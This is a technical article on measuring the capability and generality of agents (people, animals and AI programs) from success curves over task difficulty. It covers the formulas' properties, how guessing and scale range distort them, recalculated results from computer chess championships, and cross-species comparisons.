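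Because of this weighting, failures on easy items increase the spread greatly. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 20, except for half the items in one band, has a capability of 19.5 whether that band runs from 18 to 19 or from 0 to 1. Its spread is 1.12 in the first case and 4.39 in the second. An agent with low capability also gets a large spread if it solves a few of the hardest items.

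Generality is the reciprocal of spread, so a higher number means a more general agent. It is infinite for a perfect step, and one infinite value makes the average of a group infinite. Spread contains the same information and is easier to plot.

Hernández-Orallo draws six example curves in the 2018 notes. Three of the agents each have a capability of about 10.5 and a variance of 0.24 in their answers, so neither number distinguishes them, but their spreads are 1.99, 1.82 and 0.25.

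### Spread as the variability of a breaking point

If a curve starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0, capability and spread have a simple interpretation. We can treat the agent as having a breaking point T on each attempt, so that it solves the item if the difficulty is below T and fails otherwise. T can vary between attempts, and ψ(h) is the probability that T exceeds h. Statisticians call such a curve a survival function. Engineers use one for the probability that a component lasts longer than h hours.

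Capability is then the mean of the breaking point, and spread is its standard deviation. To see this, let I(h) be 1 when h is below T and 0 otherwise. For any single attempt,

T = ∫I(h) dh and T² = ∫2h·I(h) dh

The average of I(h) over many attempts is ψ(h), the share of attempts on which T is above h. The mean of T is therefore ∫ψ(h) dh = Ψ, and the mean of T² is 2∫h·ψ(h) dh = 2M. The variance of T is the mean of T² minus the square of the mean of T, so it equals 2M − Ψ², or S².

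Agent D's success drops by 0.25 at difficulty 1, by 0.5 at difficulty 2 and by 0.25 at difficulty 3. It behaves as if its breaking point were 1 a quarter of the time, 2 half the time and 3 a quarter of the time. The mean of these breaking points is 2 and their standard deviation is 0.71. Agent A always breaks at 2, so its standard deviation is 0. In the previous section, spread equaled the standard deviation of an agent's ranks on a finely divided scale because the rank the agent reaches in each game is its breaking point in that game.

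In the best-known special case, the breaking point is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The curve is then a smooth S-shape that falls through 0.5 at μ. Hernández-Orallo proves by direct integration that the agent's capability is μ and its spread is σ, and the breaking-point argument gives the same result in one line. The curve's slope at μ is −1/(σ√(2π)), so in this case generality is proportional to the steepness there. At μ, success falls at a rate of about 0.40 per unit of difficulty for an agent with a spread of 1, and about 1.60 for an agent with a spread of 0.25.

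The logistic curves of item response theory work in much the same way. If there is no guessing and every item has the same discrimination a, the spread is about 1.81/a.

These results assume that μ is several times larger than σ. If it isn't, part of the normal distribution lies below difficulty 0, where there are no items. With μ and σ both equal to 1, the agent fails 16% of even the easiest items. Its measured capability is 1.08 and its spread is 0.87, so it looks slightly more capable and more general than μ and σ indicate.

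The breaking point is a way of reading the curve and need not exist in the agent. It may vary because of Lumsden's moment-to-moment "tremor", but D's curve could equally come from a steady agent whose limits differ by domain, always stopping at 1 in a quarter of them, at 2 in half and at 3 in the rest. The difference matters to users because asking again may help with the unsteady agent but never with the steady one.

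The 2018 notes separate random slips from fixed gaps by using the agent's expected score on each item. An item counts as solved if the agent would get it right at least, say, 70% of the time, and as failed otherwise. Suppose two agents both succeed 80% of the time at every difficulty up to 5 and never beyond it. Up to that difficulty, the first has an 80% chance on each item, while the second always solves four-fifths of the items and always fails the rest. From raw averages, both have a capability of 4 and a spread of 2. With the 70% threshold, the first agent's capability rises to 5 and its spread falls to 0, while the second agent's values don't change. To apply the threshold, the tester must give each item many times or estimate the chance of success another way.

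### Why irregular curves need a different reading

The breaking-point interpretation also applies to curves that start below 1, as long as they never rise. Agent B, for example, acts as if its breaking point were 0 half the time and 4 the other half, and the standard deviation of those two values is indeed 2.

The breaking-point interpretation fails when success rises with difficulty. Agent C never solves an item at difficulty 1 and always solves one at difficulty 3, so its breaking point would always have to be above 3 and never above 1, which is impossible. Agent C's spread of 2.83 can't be a standard deviation either, because a quantity that stays between 0 and 4 can't have a standard deviation above 2.

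In general, a breaking point with mean Ψ on a scale from 0 to q can't have a variance above Ψ(q − Ψ). If an agent's S² is larger than that, its curve must rise somewhere. The converse isn't true, because a curve with a small bump can still have a low spread.

Real curves from short tests often have such bumps. The formulas still work, since they use only areas and moments, and they can still be interpreted in terms of misplaced successes and failures. But the tester can no longer justifiably describe the result as "capability, give or take the spread", as if these were the mean and standard deviation of something in the agent.

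### The eight properties

The 2021 paper lists eight properties of the two scores. The 2018 notes contain proofs of seven of them, and the paper adds the eighth, a minimum for generality.

**Translation.** Move the whole curve k units to the right and let the agent succeed on everything in the new stretch from 0 to k. Capability becomes Ψ + k. The new moment has three parts: k²/2 from the new stretch, M from the old curve, and kΨ because every old success is now k units harder. So

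2M′ − (Ψ′)² = k² + 2M + 2kΨ − (Ψ + k)² = 2M − Ψ²

and the spread doesn't change. An agent can therefore become more capable without becoming less general. Two of the curves in the 2018 notes have the same shape about 4 units apart, with capabilities of 10.50 and 14.51, and their generality is 3.98 in both cases.

The reverse move, cutting off the easiest part of the scale, is safe only if the agent would have succeeded on all of it. This matters for tests with no easy items. Suppose the items run from difficulty 5 to 9, and an agent solves everything up to 7 and nothing beyond it. The spread is 0 if the tester starts the scale at 5 or assumes success below 5. If the tester leaves the range from 0 to 5 empty, the formulas count it as failure and the spread is 4.47.

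**Compactness.** If some successes move from harder items to easier ones and the area Ψ stays the same, generality goes up, because the moment M falls and so 2M − Ψ² falls too.

**Maximum generality.** Among all curves with the same capability, the step is the only one with zero spread. This follows from the integral for S² in terms of distances from Ψ. Nothing in it can be negative, so it is zero only if the curve matches the step everywhere. (Strictly, it may differ at isolated points, which have no area.)

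**Constant curve.** Let success be c at every difficulty from 0 to q. Then Ψ = cq and M = cq²/2, so

S² = cq² − c²q² = c(1 − c)q² = Ψ(q − Ψ)

For Agent B this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4. The result depends on the length of the scale. If B kept solving half of the items up to difficulty 8, its capability and spread would both double to 4 and its generality would halve to 0.25, although its pattern of behaviour would be the same.

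**Minimum generality.** On a scale from 0 to q, the least general curve of a given capability has all its successes at the hard end, failing everything up to q − Ψ and solving everything after that. No other curve has a larger moment, because any other arrangement has some success further to the left. That moment is

M = (q² − (q − Ψ)²)/2 = qΨ − Ψ²/2

which gives S² = 2Ψ(q − Ψ), exactly twice the value for the constant curve. Agent C is this worst case, with S² = 8 against 4 for Agent B.

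**Task transitivity.** If a perfectly general agent solves one task, it solves every easier task. Its success curve is a step from 1 to 0, so any task it solves must lie below the drop, along with every easier task. Average success at those difficulties is 1, which is only possible if the agent succeeds on all the tasks there.

**Agent transitivity.** If two agents are perfectly general, the more capable one solves every task the other solves, because the difficulty of any such task is at most the weaker agent's capability, which is lower than the stronger agent's.

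Hernández-Orallo points out that an agent whose curve is higher at every difficulty can't necessarily replace a weaker one. Suppose that at some difficulty the weaker agent solves 40% of the tasks and the stronger one solves 60%. The 40% may be exactly the tasks that the stronger agent fails. To guarantee that it can replace the weaker agent, the stronger one also needs perfect generality over the weaker agent's range, meaning that it solves every task at each difficulty where the weaker agent has any success.

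Capability and spread are in units of difficulty, and generality is in the inverse of those units. The 2018 notes propose the name "bint", for basic intelligence unit. Converting the scale from bits to bytes makes capability and spread eight times smaller and generality eight times larger, so a generality of 1.41 has no meaning unless the scale is known.

### How generality makes an agent predictable

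If an agent is perfectly general, we can predict its result on any task from its capability and the task's difficulty. A tester who knew that an agent was perfectly general could find its limit on a scale of 1,000 difficulty levels with ten questions, by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time.

The same approach does not work for Agent B. Its average success and the difficulty of each item are known exactly, but it has a 50% chance of success on every item, so knowing an item's difficulty does not help predict whether it will succeed.

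Most agents fall between these extremes. Take two agents with a capability of 12 and normal curves, one with a spread of 1 and the other with a spread of 4. At difficulty 10, the first agent, which is more general, succeeds 98% of the time and the second 69%. At difficulty 14, the first succeeds 2% of the time and the second 31%. The second agent solves more hard tasks, but a user would find it harder to decide which tasks to give it.

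Spread also limits an agent's success rate when its curve isn't normal, provided the curve never rises. The agent succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks two spreads below its capability in difficulty, and at most 20% of the time on tasks two spreads above it. At three spreads, the limits are 90% and 10%. These limits come from a standard inequality on how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean. They are weaker than the figures for the normal curve because they hold for every curve that never rises.

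Irregular curves offer no such guarantee at any single difficulty. An agent can have a fairly small spread and still fail every task in one narrow band of difficulty, as long as the band isn't too far below its capability. The curve also predicts only the average success over a band. If an agent solves 98% of the tasks at some difficulty because it always fails one rare kind, it will fail nearly every time for a user who mostly needs that kind.

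### Normalised generality

Γ depends on the unit of difficulty. Normalised generality, γ, avoids this by comparing the agent's spread with the best and worst possible for its capability.

On a scale from 0 to q, the properties above give three reference values for an agent of capability Ψ:

| Curve | S² | Agent | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step down | 0 | A | +1 |
| Constant | Ψ(q − Ψ) | B | 0 |
| Step up | 2Ψ(q − Ψ) | C | −1 |

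The squared spreads are evenly spaced, so the simplest way to get γ is to draw a straight line through the three points:

γ = 1 − S²/(Ψ(q − Ψ))

For Agent D, this gives 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875. If the curve never rises, the fraction can also be read as the variance of the breaking point divided by the largest variance possible with that mean on that scale.

Equation 6 in the 2021 paper differs from this formula. It takes the square root of a quantity that is negative for every agent with less spread than the constant curve. For Agent D, that quantity is (0.5 − 4)/4 = −0.875, which has no real square root. Only agents with γ at or below 0 would get a value, so the equation as printed can't have produced the positive averages that the paper reports, such as 0.75 and 0.84 for the iris classifiers.

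Two repairs keep the intended values of +1, 0 and −1. One is to drop the square root, which gives the straight-line formula. The other is to take the root of the distance without its sign and put the sign back afterwards. Agent D then gets √0.875 = 0.94 instead of 0.875. (Using plain spreads instead of their squares doesn't work, because Agent A would get 2.41.)

The published averages don't show which repair the calculations used, and the choice affects what the averages mean. If an agent has γ = 0.75, its squared spread is 25% of the constant curve's with no root, and 44% with a signed root. Averages and correlations can also change. The choice doesn't affect which agents have negative γ, which of two agents has the higher γ, or which agents have a γ of exactly +1, 0 or −1.

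Hernández-Orallo's public R code has numbered versions of the analysis functions, accessed through a common wrapper file, so anyone reproducing a published γ should report which version they used as well as the formula.

With either repair, normalisation can reverse the order of two agents. Suppose a fifth agent solves half of the items in the easiest band and nothing else. Its spread is 0.5, lower than D's 0.71, so it is more general than D by Γ. But the largest possible spread is smaller for an agent with so little capability, and by the straight-line formula its γ is 0.857, slightly below D's 0.875.

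γ also depends on where the scale ends. If the tester extends the scale from 4 to 8 and Agent D fails all the new items, its capability, spread and Γ don't change at all. Its γ rises from 0.875 to 0.958, because a longer scale allows for much larger spreads and D's looks small in comparison. Adding impossible items is thus an easy way to raise γ, and two values of γ are only comparable if the scales extend about equally far beyond what the agents can do. And for an agent that solves every item or fails every item, Ψ(q − Ψ) is zero and γ has no value.

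## Misleading scores and conflicting formulas

### Guessing

Suppose an agent knows everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it, on a scale that runs to 20. If it has to write out its answers, its capability is 5 and its spread is 0. Now suppose the tester turns every question into a multiple-choice item with four options, and the agent guesses whenever it doesn't know. It gets a quarter of the harder items right, so

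Ψ = 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 8.75

S = √(2 × 59.375 − 8.75²) = 6.5

The agent knows exactly what it knew before. It now looks 75% more capable, and it has gone from perfectly general to rather erratic.

The size of the error depends on how many items in the battery the agent can only guess at. If the scale stopped at 10, the guesses would raise capability only to 6.25 and spread to 2.2. If the scale had no upper limit, both would be infinite.

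When an agent can guess, its success rate usually levels off at the guessing rate as difficulty rises, instead of falling to 0. The guessing rate is a quarter with four options and a half with two. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo point out that allowing for guessing makes sense in tasks such as classification, but not in a video game where a random player would score poorly.

Lucky successes can also raise an agent's generality score if they fall on easy items. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues scored some programs that give the same letter as the answer to every letter series. These programs had low generality, except for the one that always answered "a", which was the correct answer to a few of the easy series.

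The standard correction rescales each success rate p using the guessing rate c:

corrected success = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With c = 0.25, a success rate of 0.25 becomes 0 and a rate of 1 stays at 1, which restores the step at difficulty 5. The correction assumes that the agent always guesses. If another agent with the same knowledge leaves the hard items blank, its success rate of 0 there becomes −0.33, and its capability falls from 5 to 0. To avoid this, the tester can credit each blank with 0.25 before applying the correction.

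Some corrected rates also fall below 0 by chance, and rounding them up to 0 biases the results. For example, if the bands are one unit wide with ten items each, rounding up leaves an average success of about 0.075 in every band where the agent only guesses. This is enough to give the average curve a capability of 6.1 and a spread of about 4. Keeping the negative rates avoids this bias, but it can make 2M − Ψ² negative, which leaves the spread undefined. Using more items per band reduces both problems.

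Hernández-Orallo's acceptability threshold also deals with guessing. It counts an item as solved only if the agent's expected success on it is at least, say, 70%, so an item that the agent gets right a quarter of the time counts as failed. The tester must estimate expected success from repeated attempts, though, and a few attempts may not be enough. In ten attempts at a four-option item, a guesser gets seven or more right only 0.35% of the time. With two options, this happens 17% of the time, and with 20 attempts the guesser still reaches 70% about 6% of the time. The tester should also shuffle the options between attempts, because an agent that always picks the first one would otherwise repeat the same lucky guess.

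In some contests no correction will help. In matching pennies, one player tries to choose the same side of a coin as the other, who tries to avoid a match. Any strategy averages 0.5 against a player that chooses at random. Hernández-Orallo notes that if many opponents choose at random, it becomes very difficult for any agent to be general.

### Unstable answers and fixed gaps

Agent B from the last section succeeds half the time at every difficulty from 0 to 4. It could have a 50% chance of solving each item, or it could always solve the same half of the items at each difficulty and always fail the rest. Both versions have the same curve, with a capability of 2 and a spread of 2, but only the second has a fixed set of items it can't solve.

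The two versions respond differently to the methods that testers use:

| Method | Tosses a coin on every item | Always solves the same half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw curve | Ψ = 2, S = 2 | Ψ = 2, S = 2 |
| Threshold of 70% | Ψ = 0, S = 0 | Ψ = 2, S = 2 |
| Threshold of 50% | Ψ = 4, S = 0 | Ψ = 2, S = 2 |
| Person reliability, one sitting | Low | Low |
| Person-fit statistic, one sitting | Poor fit | Poor fit |
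| Disagreement between two sittings | Half of the items | None |

The threshold removes instability, but the coin-tosser's result depends on where the tester sets it. At 70% the coin-tosser solves nothing, and at 50% it solves everything. Its spread is 0 in both cases, so its generality is infinite, even at 70%, where it has no capability. The tester should therefore choose a threshold that suits the intended use before seeing the results. A user who can check answers and try again may accept 50%, while one who can't may need 99%.

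Person reliability is 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of Lumsden's "tremor" in a person's ability, so in concept it captures the coin-tosser's problem. But anyone who estimates it from the slope of one curve assumes that instability caused the slope. Hernández-Orallo objects that an agent with perfectly constant ability can still have a flat curve, because it consistently fails some easy problems.

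Person-fit statistics compare someone's pattern of answers with the pattern that a model predicts. Testers use them to find cases such as a weak student who copied some hard answers from a strong neighbour, or a strong student who misread easy questions because their English was poor. The disagreement index is one of the statistics closest to Hernández-Orallo's measure. If four items are ranked from 1 (easiest) to 4 (hardest) and a person solves items 1, 2 and 4, the ranks of the solved items add up to 7. In the perfect pattern, the person would solve the three easiest items, whose ranks add up to 6, so the disagreement is 1.

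If each of these items fills a band one unit wide, the disagreement is exactly half the squared spread. This relationship no longer holds when the items are unevenly spaced. Moving the hardest item much further up the scale increases the spread but leaves the disagreement at 1, because the item's rank is still 4.

Neither person-fit statistics nor person reliability can separate the two versions of Agent B after one sitting, because both versions can produce the same answers. A second sitting can. Let pᵢ be the agent's chance of solving item i. Within a band of difficulty,

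ψ(1 − ψ) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total variance of right and wrong answers in the band. On the right, the first term is the part due to instability and the second is the part due to fixed differences between items. If the two sittings are independent, the first term is half the share of items on which they disagree. Suppose an agent solves 60% of a band and its two sittings disagree on 20% of the items. The total variance is then 0.24, with 0.10 from instability and 0.14 from fixed differences.

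People may remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. A program that always gives the same output for the same input will look perfectly consistent, so the tester also needs to vary the wording or other details that shouldn't matter.

### Where the scale begins and ends

Adding impossible items raises Agent D's normalised generality and leaves its spread unchanged, and trivial items have the same effect:

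| Battery | Ψ | S | Γ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale, 0 to 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.875 |
| Four units of impossible items added | 2 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.958 |
| Four units of trivial items added | 6 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.958 |
| Both added | 6 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.986 |
| Easier half only | 1.75 | 0.43 | 2.31 | 0.571 |
| Harder half only, renumbered from 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 2.31 | 0.571 |

Cutting the scale is worse than extending it, because cutting moves the two measures in opposite directions. With only half of the scale, D looks more general by Γ, since the cut removes some of its misplaced successes or failures. It looks less general by γ, since the spread of the constant curve has shrunk even more. This problem is likely when testers reuse data from ordinary mental tests, which lack the easiest and hardest items.

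A battery that runs from items every agent solves to items every agent fails avoids distorting the spread, but it doesn't make γ comparable between batteries. A report of γ should therefore also give the length of the scale and the agent's capability and spread, so that readers can recalculate γ for a scale of another length.

### Two chess championships

The World Computer Chess Championships of 2005 (Reykjavik, 12 programs) and 2015 (Leiden, nine programs) seem to show range effects. Each opponent counts as an item, and its difficulty is its final score in the tournament. In the 2018 notes, the average Γ is 0.52 for Reykjavik and 0.87 for Leiden, so the 2015 programs seem more general. In the summary of results by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, the order is reversed, with an average γ of 0.73 for Reykjavik and 0.41 for Leiden. But a figure caption in the same paper describes Leiden as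 the tournament with the higher average generality.

The Leiden results are public, in ICGA's *WCCC 2015* (2015), a page from the International Computer Games Association, so it is possible to redo the calculation. The capability and generality that the 2018 notes print for all nine programs follow from these rules:

- An opponent's difficulty is its final score plus half a point.
- Each program gets an imaginary draw against itself.
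- The curve starts at 1 at difficulty 0 and ends at 0 at difficulty 9.
- Straight lines join the points, and opponents with equal scores share one point.

Applying the straight-line formula for γ to these nine curves gives an average of 0.85, about twice the published 0.41. The same formula works for Reykjavik, using the capabilities and generalities in the 2018 notes and a scale that ends at 12. It gives an average γ of 0.73 and a correlation of 0.09 between γ and capability, and both match the published figures. (The signed-root repair of the paper's printed equation would give an average of 0.84, so the Reykjavik calculation evidently used the straight line.)

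The most likely explanation is a copying error, because the paper's summary gives Leiden and the letter series the same average γ (0.41) and the same correlation (0.32). The recalculated correlation for Leiden is −0.53, which differs in sign as well as size. Hernandez-Orallo's public R code includes a script for the chess tournaments, and running it should settle the question.

If 0.85 is right, both measures rate the 2015 programs as more general, but the evidence for this is thin. Fridolin has the highest Γ in either tournament, 2.28, yet ICGA's results show that it lost all eight of its games in Leiden. Its capability of 0.62 comes entirely from the starting point of the curve and the imaginary draw against itself. An agent with almost no successes can't have many misplaced ones, so its spread is small and its generality is high. Without Fridolin, the Leiden average falls from 0.87 to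 0.69.

A single game greatly lowered the average γ in Reykjavik. Zappa, the winner, drew with last-placed Fute and beat everyone else, while Fute lost all its other games. The draw counted as a failure for Zappa against its easiest opponent and a success for Fute against its hardest, the most heavily penalised result for each. Their γ values are roughly a third and a quarter, the lowest in the tournament. If Zappa had won that game, the Reykjavik average would have been about 0.84, practically the same as Leiden's 0.85.

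### Short tests and wide bands

In a chess tournament, each level of difficulty often contains only one game. Tests with so little data at each level give noisy scores and, on average, make agents look more general than they are.

If each of the four bands has one item, Agent D's results form a perfect step unless it fails the second item and solves the third. The chance of that is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, so D's measured generality is infinite about 94% of the time.

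The bias comes from squaring the capability in S² = 2M − Ψ². Measured capability is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and the average of its square is greater than the square of its average. If the items in each band are a random sample, then

average measured S² = true S² − variance of measured Ψ

Agent D's true S² is 0.5, but the measured value averages 0.125 with one item per band and 0.46 with ten. Agent B's true S² is 4, and the measured value averages 3 with one item per band and 3.9 with ten.

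The tester can correct for this by adding an estimate of the variance back to S². For a band of width w with n items and a measured success rate ψ, the amount to add is w²ψ(1 − ψ)/(n − 1), which requires at least two items per band. The correction fixes the average but doesn't remove the noise, so the tester should also report a range for the spread. The tester can estimate this range by repeatedly drawing random samples of items within each band and recalculating the spread.

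Generality exaggerates the remaining noise because it is the reciprocal of the spread. If two tests of the same agent give spreads of 0.5 and 1.5, the average spread is 1, which gives a generality of 1, but the average of the two generalities is 1.33. It is safer to average the squared spreads and then convert the result to a generality.

Wide bands cause the opposite error, because they make a perfect step look gradual. A perfect step can produce a measured spread of up to half the band's width, so any smaller spread is also compatible with one. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues grouped the rats' trials in the odour span task into bands 10 odours wide, so even a rat with a perfect memory for a fixed number of odours could have a measured spread of 5 odours.

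Narrower bands reduce this error and leave the noise in the capability score about the same, as long as the items are spread evenly over the scale. Halving the width leaves half as many items in each band, which makes the curve more jagged, but each band also counts for half as much and there are twice as many bands. A jagged curve is a problem mainly for methods that need its slope. In the letter-series test, one program's curve zigzagged so much that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues could not compare its slope with a person's, but they could still calculate its area and moment.

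### Formulas that rank agents differently

Even with a perfect curve, different formulas for generality can rank agents differently. The table applies several formulas to the four agents from the last section. A solves exactly the tasks in the easier half of the difficulty scale, and C solves exactly those in the harder half.

| Score | A | B | C | D | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
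| 1/S | Infinite | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.41 | Does the agent solve everything up to its limit and nothing beyond? |
| Inverse of the summed variance within bands | Infinite | 1 | Infinite | 2.67 | How well does difficulty predict its results? |
| Inverse dispersion of its successes | 1.22 | 0.61 | 1.22 | 0.94 | How narrow a stretch of difficulty do its successes cover? |
| Correlation of difficulty with success per band | −0.89 | None | 0.89 | −0.99 | How close is its curve to a sloping straight line? |
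| Average success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | How often does it solve a random item? |

The correlation between success and difficulty is a misleading shortcut because it favours a straight-line decline over a step. D gets a stronger negative correlation than A because D's success falls almost in a straight line. Even with individual right and wrong answers in place of band averages, Hernández-Orallo gives the correlation for a perfect step as −0.866 rather than −1.

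The within-band variance is the 2018 formula of Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, whose final paper is *Dual Indicators to Analyse AI Benchmarks* (2020). They began with a simpler score called regularity, the inverse of the variance of all an agent's results. When answers are either right or wrong, all four agents score 4 because they have the same average. To account for difficulty, they then calculated the variance at each difficulty level, added up the variances and took the inverse. Agent D's variances are 0, 0.1875, 0.1875 and 0, which add up to 0.375, so its score is 1/0.375, or about 2.67.

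This is a good measure of predictability. If a user forecasts an agent's results using its success rate at each difficulty, the average squared error of the forecast equals the variance at that difficulty. A and C have a variance of 0 everywhere, so a user who knows their curves can predict every result.

But Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo describe generality as being consistently good at easy problems and bad at difficult ones, and C does the reverse. The score doesn't reflect this because the formula doesn't use the order of the bands. For the same reason, an agent that fails half of the easiest band gets the same score as one that fails half of the hardest band it can reach, whereas the 2021 formula penalises the first much more heavily. The flaw probably had a limited effect on the video-game study, since a difficulty scale built from the programs' own results makes it hard for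 many of them to do better on difficult games than on easy ones.

*On the Measure of a Model* has a more serious problem. It cites the 2021 metric and presents its own formula as following from it, but the two are different. The formula in the 2025 paper is

S² = ∫(h − h̄)²ψ(h) dh

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the agent's successes. Generality is again 1/S. The formula measures how far the successes are from their own average, wherever that average is. The 2021 formula measures how far they are from a step that starts at difficulty 0.

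Agents A and C therefore tie at 1.22. Each succeeds only within a range of difficulty two units wide, and S is the same whether that range is at the easy end, as for A, or at the hard end, as for C. According to the paper, a small S means that success is concentrated on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly, but C has the same small S with no success on the easier tasks.

The formula also penalises capability. For a perfect step that drops at difficulty L, S² is L³/12. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 therefore gets a generality of 0.31, and one that solves everything up to 10 gets 0.11, although both are infinitely general by the 2021 formula. A specialist that solves only the tasks between difficulties 15 and 16 scores 3.46, which is 64 times the score of an agent that solves everything up to 16.

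Part of this happens because the formula doesn't divide the integral by the area under the curve, as a true variance of the successes' difficulty would. As a result, S² is in cubed units of difficulty, so S can't be in the same units as difficulty. Dividing fixes the units, but A and C still tie, now at 1.73, and the step at 10 still scores half as much as the step at 5. The printed formula can't measure generality in the 2021 sense, although its S could help measure how wide a range of difficulty an agent's successes cover.

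The same paper also formally defines generality as a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks. This is the average success in the last row of the table, where all four agents tie if the tasks are spread evenly over the scale. The paper later argues that evaluation needs the shape of the curve, because two systems can have the same average while one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest. Its formal definition, however, gives those two systems the same generality score.

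## Comparing humans, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the same measure to people solving mazes, rats remembering smells, orangutans handling physical puzzles and programs playing video games. The table gives the average normalised generality, γ, in each test except those of the chess programs and iris classifiers discussed earlier.

| Test | Subjects | Source of difficulty | Mean γ | γ for patternless results |
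|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's Kt | 0.41 | 0 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0 |
| Odour span | 10 rats | Number of earlier odours | 0.28 | 0 |
| Physical tasks | 53 orangutans | Ranks | 0.74 | About 0.72 |
| Primate battery | Humans, chimpanzees, orangutans | Reference distribution | 0.91 | Depends on the distribution |
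| Atari games | 23 programs | Programs that do worse than a human | 0.88 | About 0.67 |
| Atari games | 23 programs, 1 human | Ranks | 0.83 | About 0.67 |
| General video games | 23 programs | Ranks | 0.78 | About 0.67 |

The last column is a rough calculation, not a published result. It uses the straight-line formula to estimate the average γ for subjects with no consistent pattern of success. When difficulty comes from the items, "patternless" means that success is unrelated to difficulty, which gives a γ of 0. When difficulty comes from other agents' results, even patternless subjects get a high γ, for reasons covered in the discussions of the orangutans and the video games. The table therefore can't be used to rank species, and orangutans' γ of 0.74 doesn't make them more general than people, whose γ is 0.31.

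### People on mazes and letter series

Researchers first used Elithorn's mazes to study the frontal lobes, and results on them correlate strongly with several intelligence tests. The average γ was 0.31, so people did better on the easier mazes, but not by much. Some people came close to a perfect step, while 66 participants (13.31%) had a negative γ. The straight-line formula gives a negative γ when the average difficulty of the mazes a person solved is above the middle of the scale.

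Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that these 66 people may have used special strategies, such as greedily collecting dots or staying near the middle of the maze. Such strategies work on some mazes and fail on others, regardless of difficulty. But with only 23 mazes, bad luck could also produce a negative γ. If everyone had a true γ of 0.31 and a capability near the middle of the scale, and the mazes were evenly spaced in difficulty, bad luck alone would give about 8% of participants a negative γ, so it could explain more than half of the 66. A second test would help separate the two explanations, because people with a fixed strategy should get a negative γ again and most of the unlucky people should not.

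Generality differed little between groups of people. Men averaged 0.32 and women 0.29, but a larger share of men scored below zero (14.29%, compared with 11.79% of women). Those percentages fit 43 of 301 men and 23 of 195 women, a difference that chance could easily produce. Younger people were usually more general, and education made almost no difference. No single statistical factor explained more than 12.3% of the variance in the maze results, so this population had no dominant g factor, although some people in it were highly general.

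The letter-series test allows a direct comparison between people and programs. Of its 35 items, 20 asked for the next letter in a series and 15 for a missing one. The 48 people averaged 0.45, and all 60 people and programs together averaged 0.41, which implies an average of about 0.25 for the 12 programs.

That average is not very informative about machines, because six of the 12 programs each answer every item with one fixed letter, and a seventh, called "last", did similarly badly. Adding another fixed-letter program would lower the average further. Among the other five, MagicHaskeller, a system that writes programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, came out near the middle of the human range on both capability and generality. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions, "repdiff" and "alternate", had very high capability scores, between 11 and 12, but were less general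 than most people. They solved some difficult series that follow a progression but failed simpler series that follow other patterns.

These two programs are the paper's clearest example of machine specialisation. A computational formula set the difficulty scale, so the programs don't look specialised merely because people found different items hard.

### Distorted photographs and remembered odours

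The object-recognition data came from 1,472 anonymous people, five macaques and six neural networks. The people counted as one group, the macaques as another, and each network as its own, with 240 results per group. People had the highest capability and generality, and the network GoogLeNet v3 came second on both.

People and macaques scored above 0.6 on all images with a difficulty of 2 or less, and none of the networks did. This is a low bar, since guessing between two pictures is right half of the time, unless the published scores already allow for guessing. GoogLeNet v3 still ranked above the macaques in generality, even though the macaques were more reliable on the easiest images. A user who is worried about failures on easy items therefore needs to look at the left end of the curve as well as at γ.

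The images also covered only a small range of difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that this may have made the most capable groups look the most general. Because the data are averages for whole groups, they can't show how general any one person or macaque was.

The rats' results cast doubt on "span length", a common measure of memory in the odour span task, equal to the number of correct choices in a row from the start of the session, minus one. This measure makes sense if a rat remembers every odour up to some limit and then starts to fail, which would give a step curve. But the ten rats' curves were nearly flat, with an average γ of 0.28. Their success declined slightly, starting well before any plausible limit and continuing well after it.

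If the curve is flat, span length mostly measures luck. A hypothetical rat that chooses correctly 90% of the time, however many odours it has met, has no memory limit. It still averages only nine correct choices before its first error, so its average span is 8. In one session out of ten it fails on the first trial, and in about one out of eight it gets at least 20 right in a row. A rat that is right 95% of the time makes half as many errors, but its average span is 18, more than twice as long.

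Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that the low generality casts doubt on the idea of a working-memory capacity beyond which success falls sharply, but the data don't rule out such a limit. The results are averaged over sessions of 36, 48 and 72 odours, and a rat whose limit was sharp in each session but changed between sessions would also have a gently sloping average curve. Guessing flattens the curve too. If a rat chooses between one old odour and one new one, it is right half the time even when it has forgotten everything. A rat that remembered odours perfectly over the first half of the scale and guessed over the second half would have a γ of 0.67 instead of 1. That is still well above 0.28, so guessing alone is unlikely to explain the low generality unless the limit is very low.

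### Apes compared with other apes

The 53 orangutans each took five physical tasks, which had no intrinsic difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore used the rank method, in which an animal succeeds at a given level of difficulty if it does better than a given share of the others. The average γ was 0.74.

The orangutans' published γ of 0.74 is close to what they would get if their results on different tasks were unrelated. Suppose each orangutan's rank on each task were drawn independently at random. The spread of its curve is the standard deviation of its five ranks, which can't be very large on average because random ranks include many middling values. With five tasks, no ties and finely spaced cut-offs, the average γ would be about 0.72, though ties and coarser cut-offs would change this somewhat. The published figure is therefore very weak evidence that the orangutans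 were general, and it doesn't show that they were specialised either.

The Primate Cognition Test Battery compares species directly on physical and social tasks. Its human participants were young children. The average γ was 0.91, the highest in the table, but this figure combines humans, chimpanzees and orangutans, so it can't show which species was the most general.

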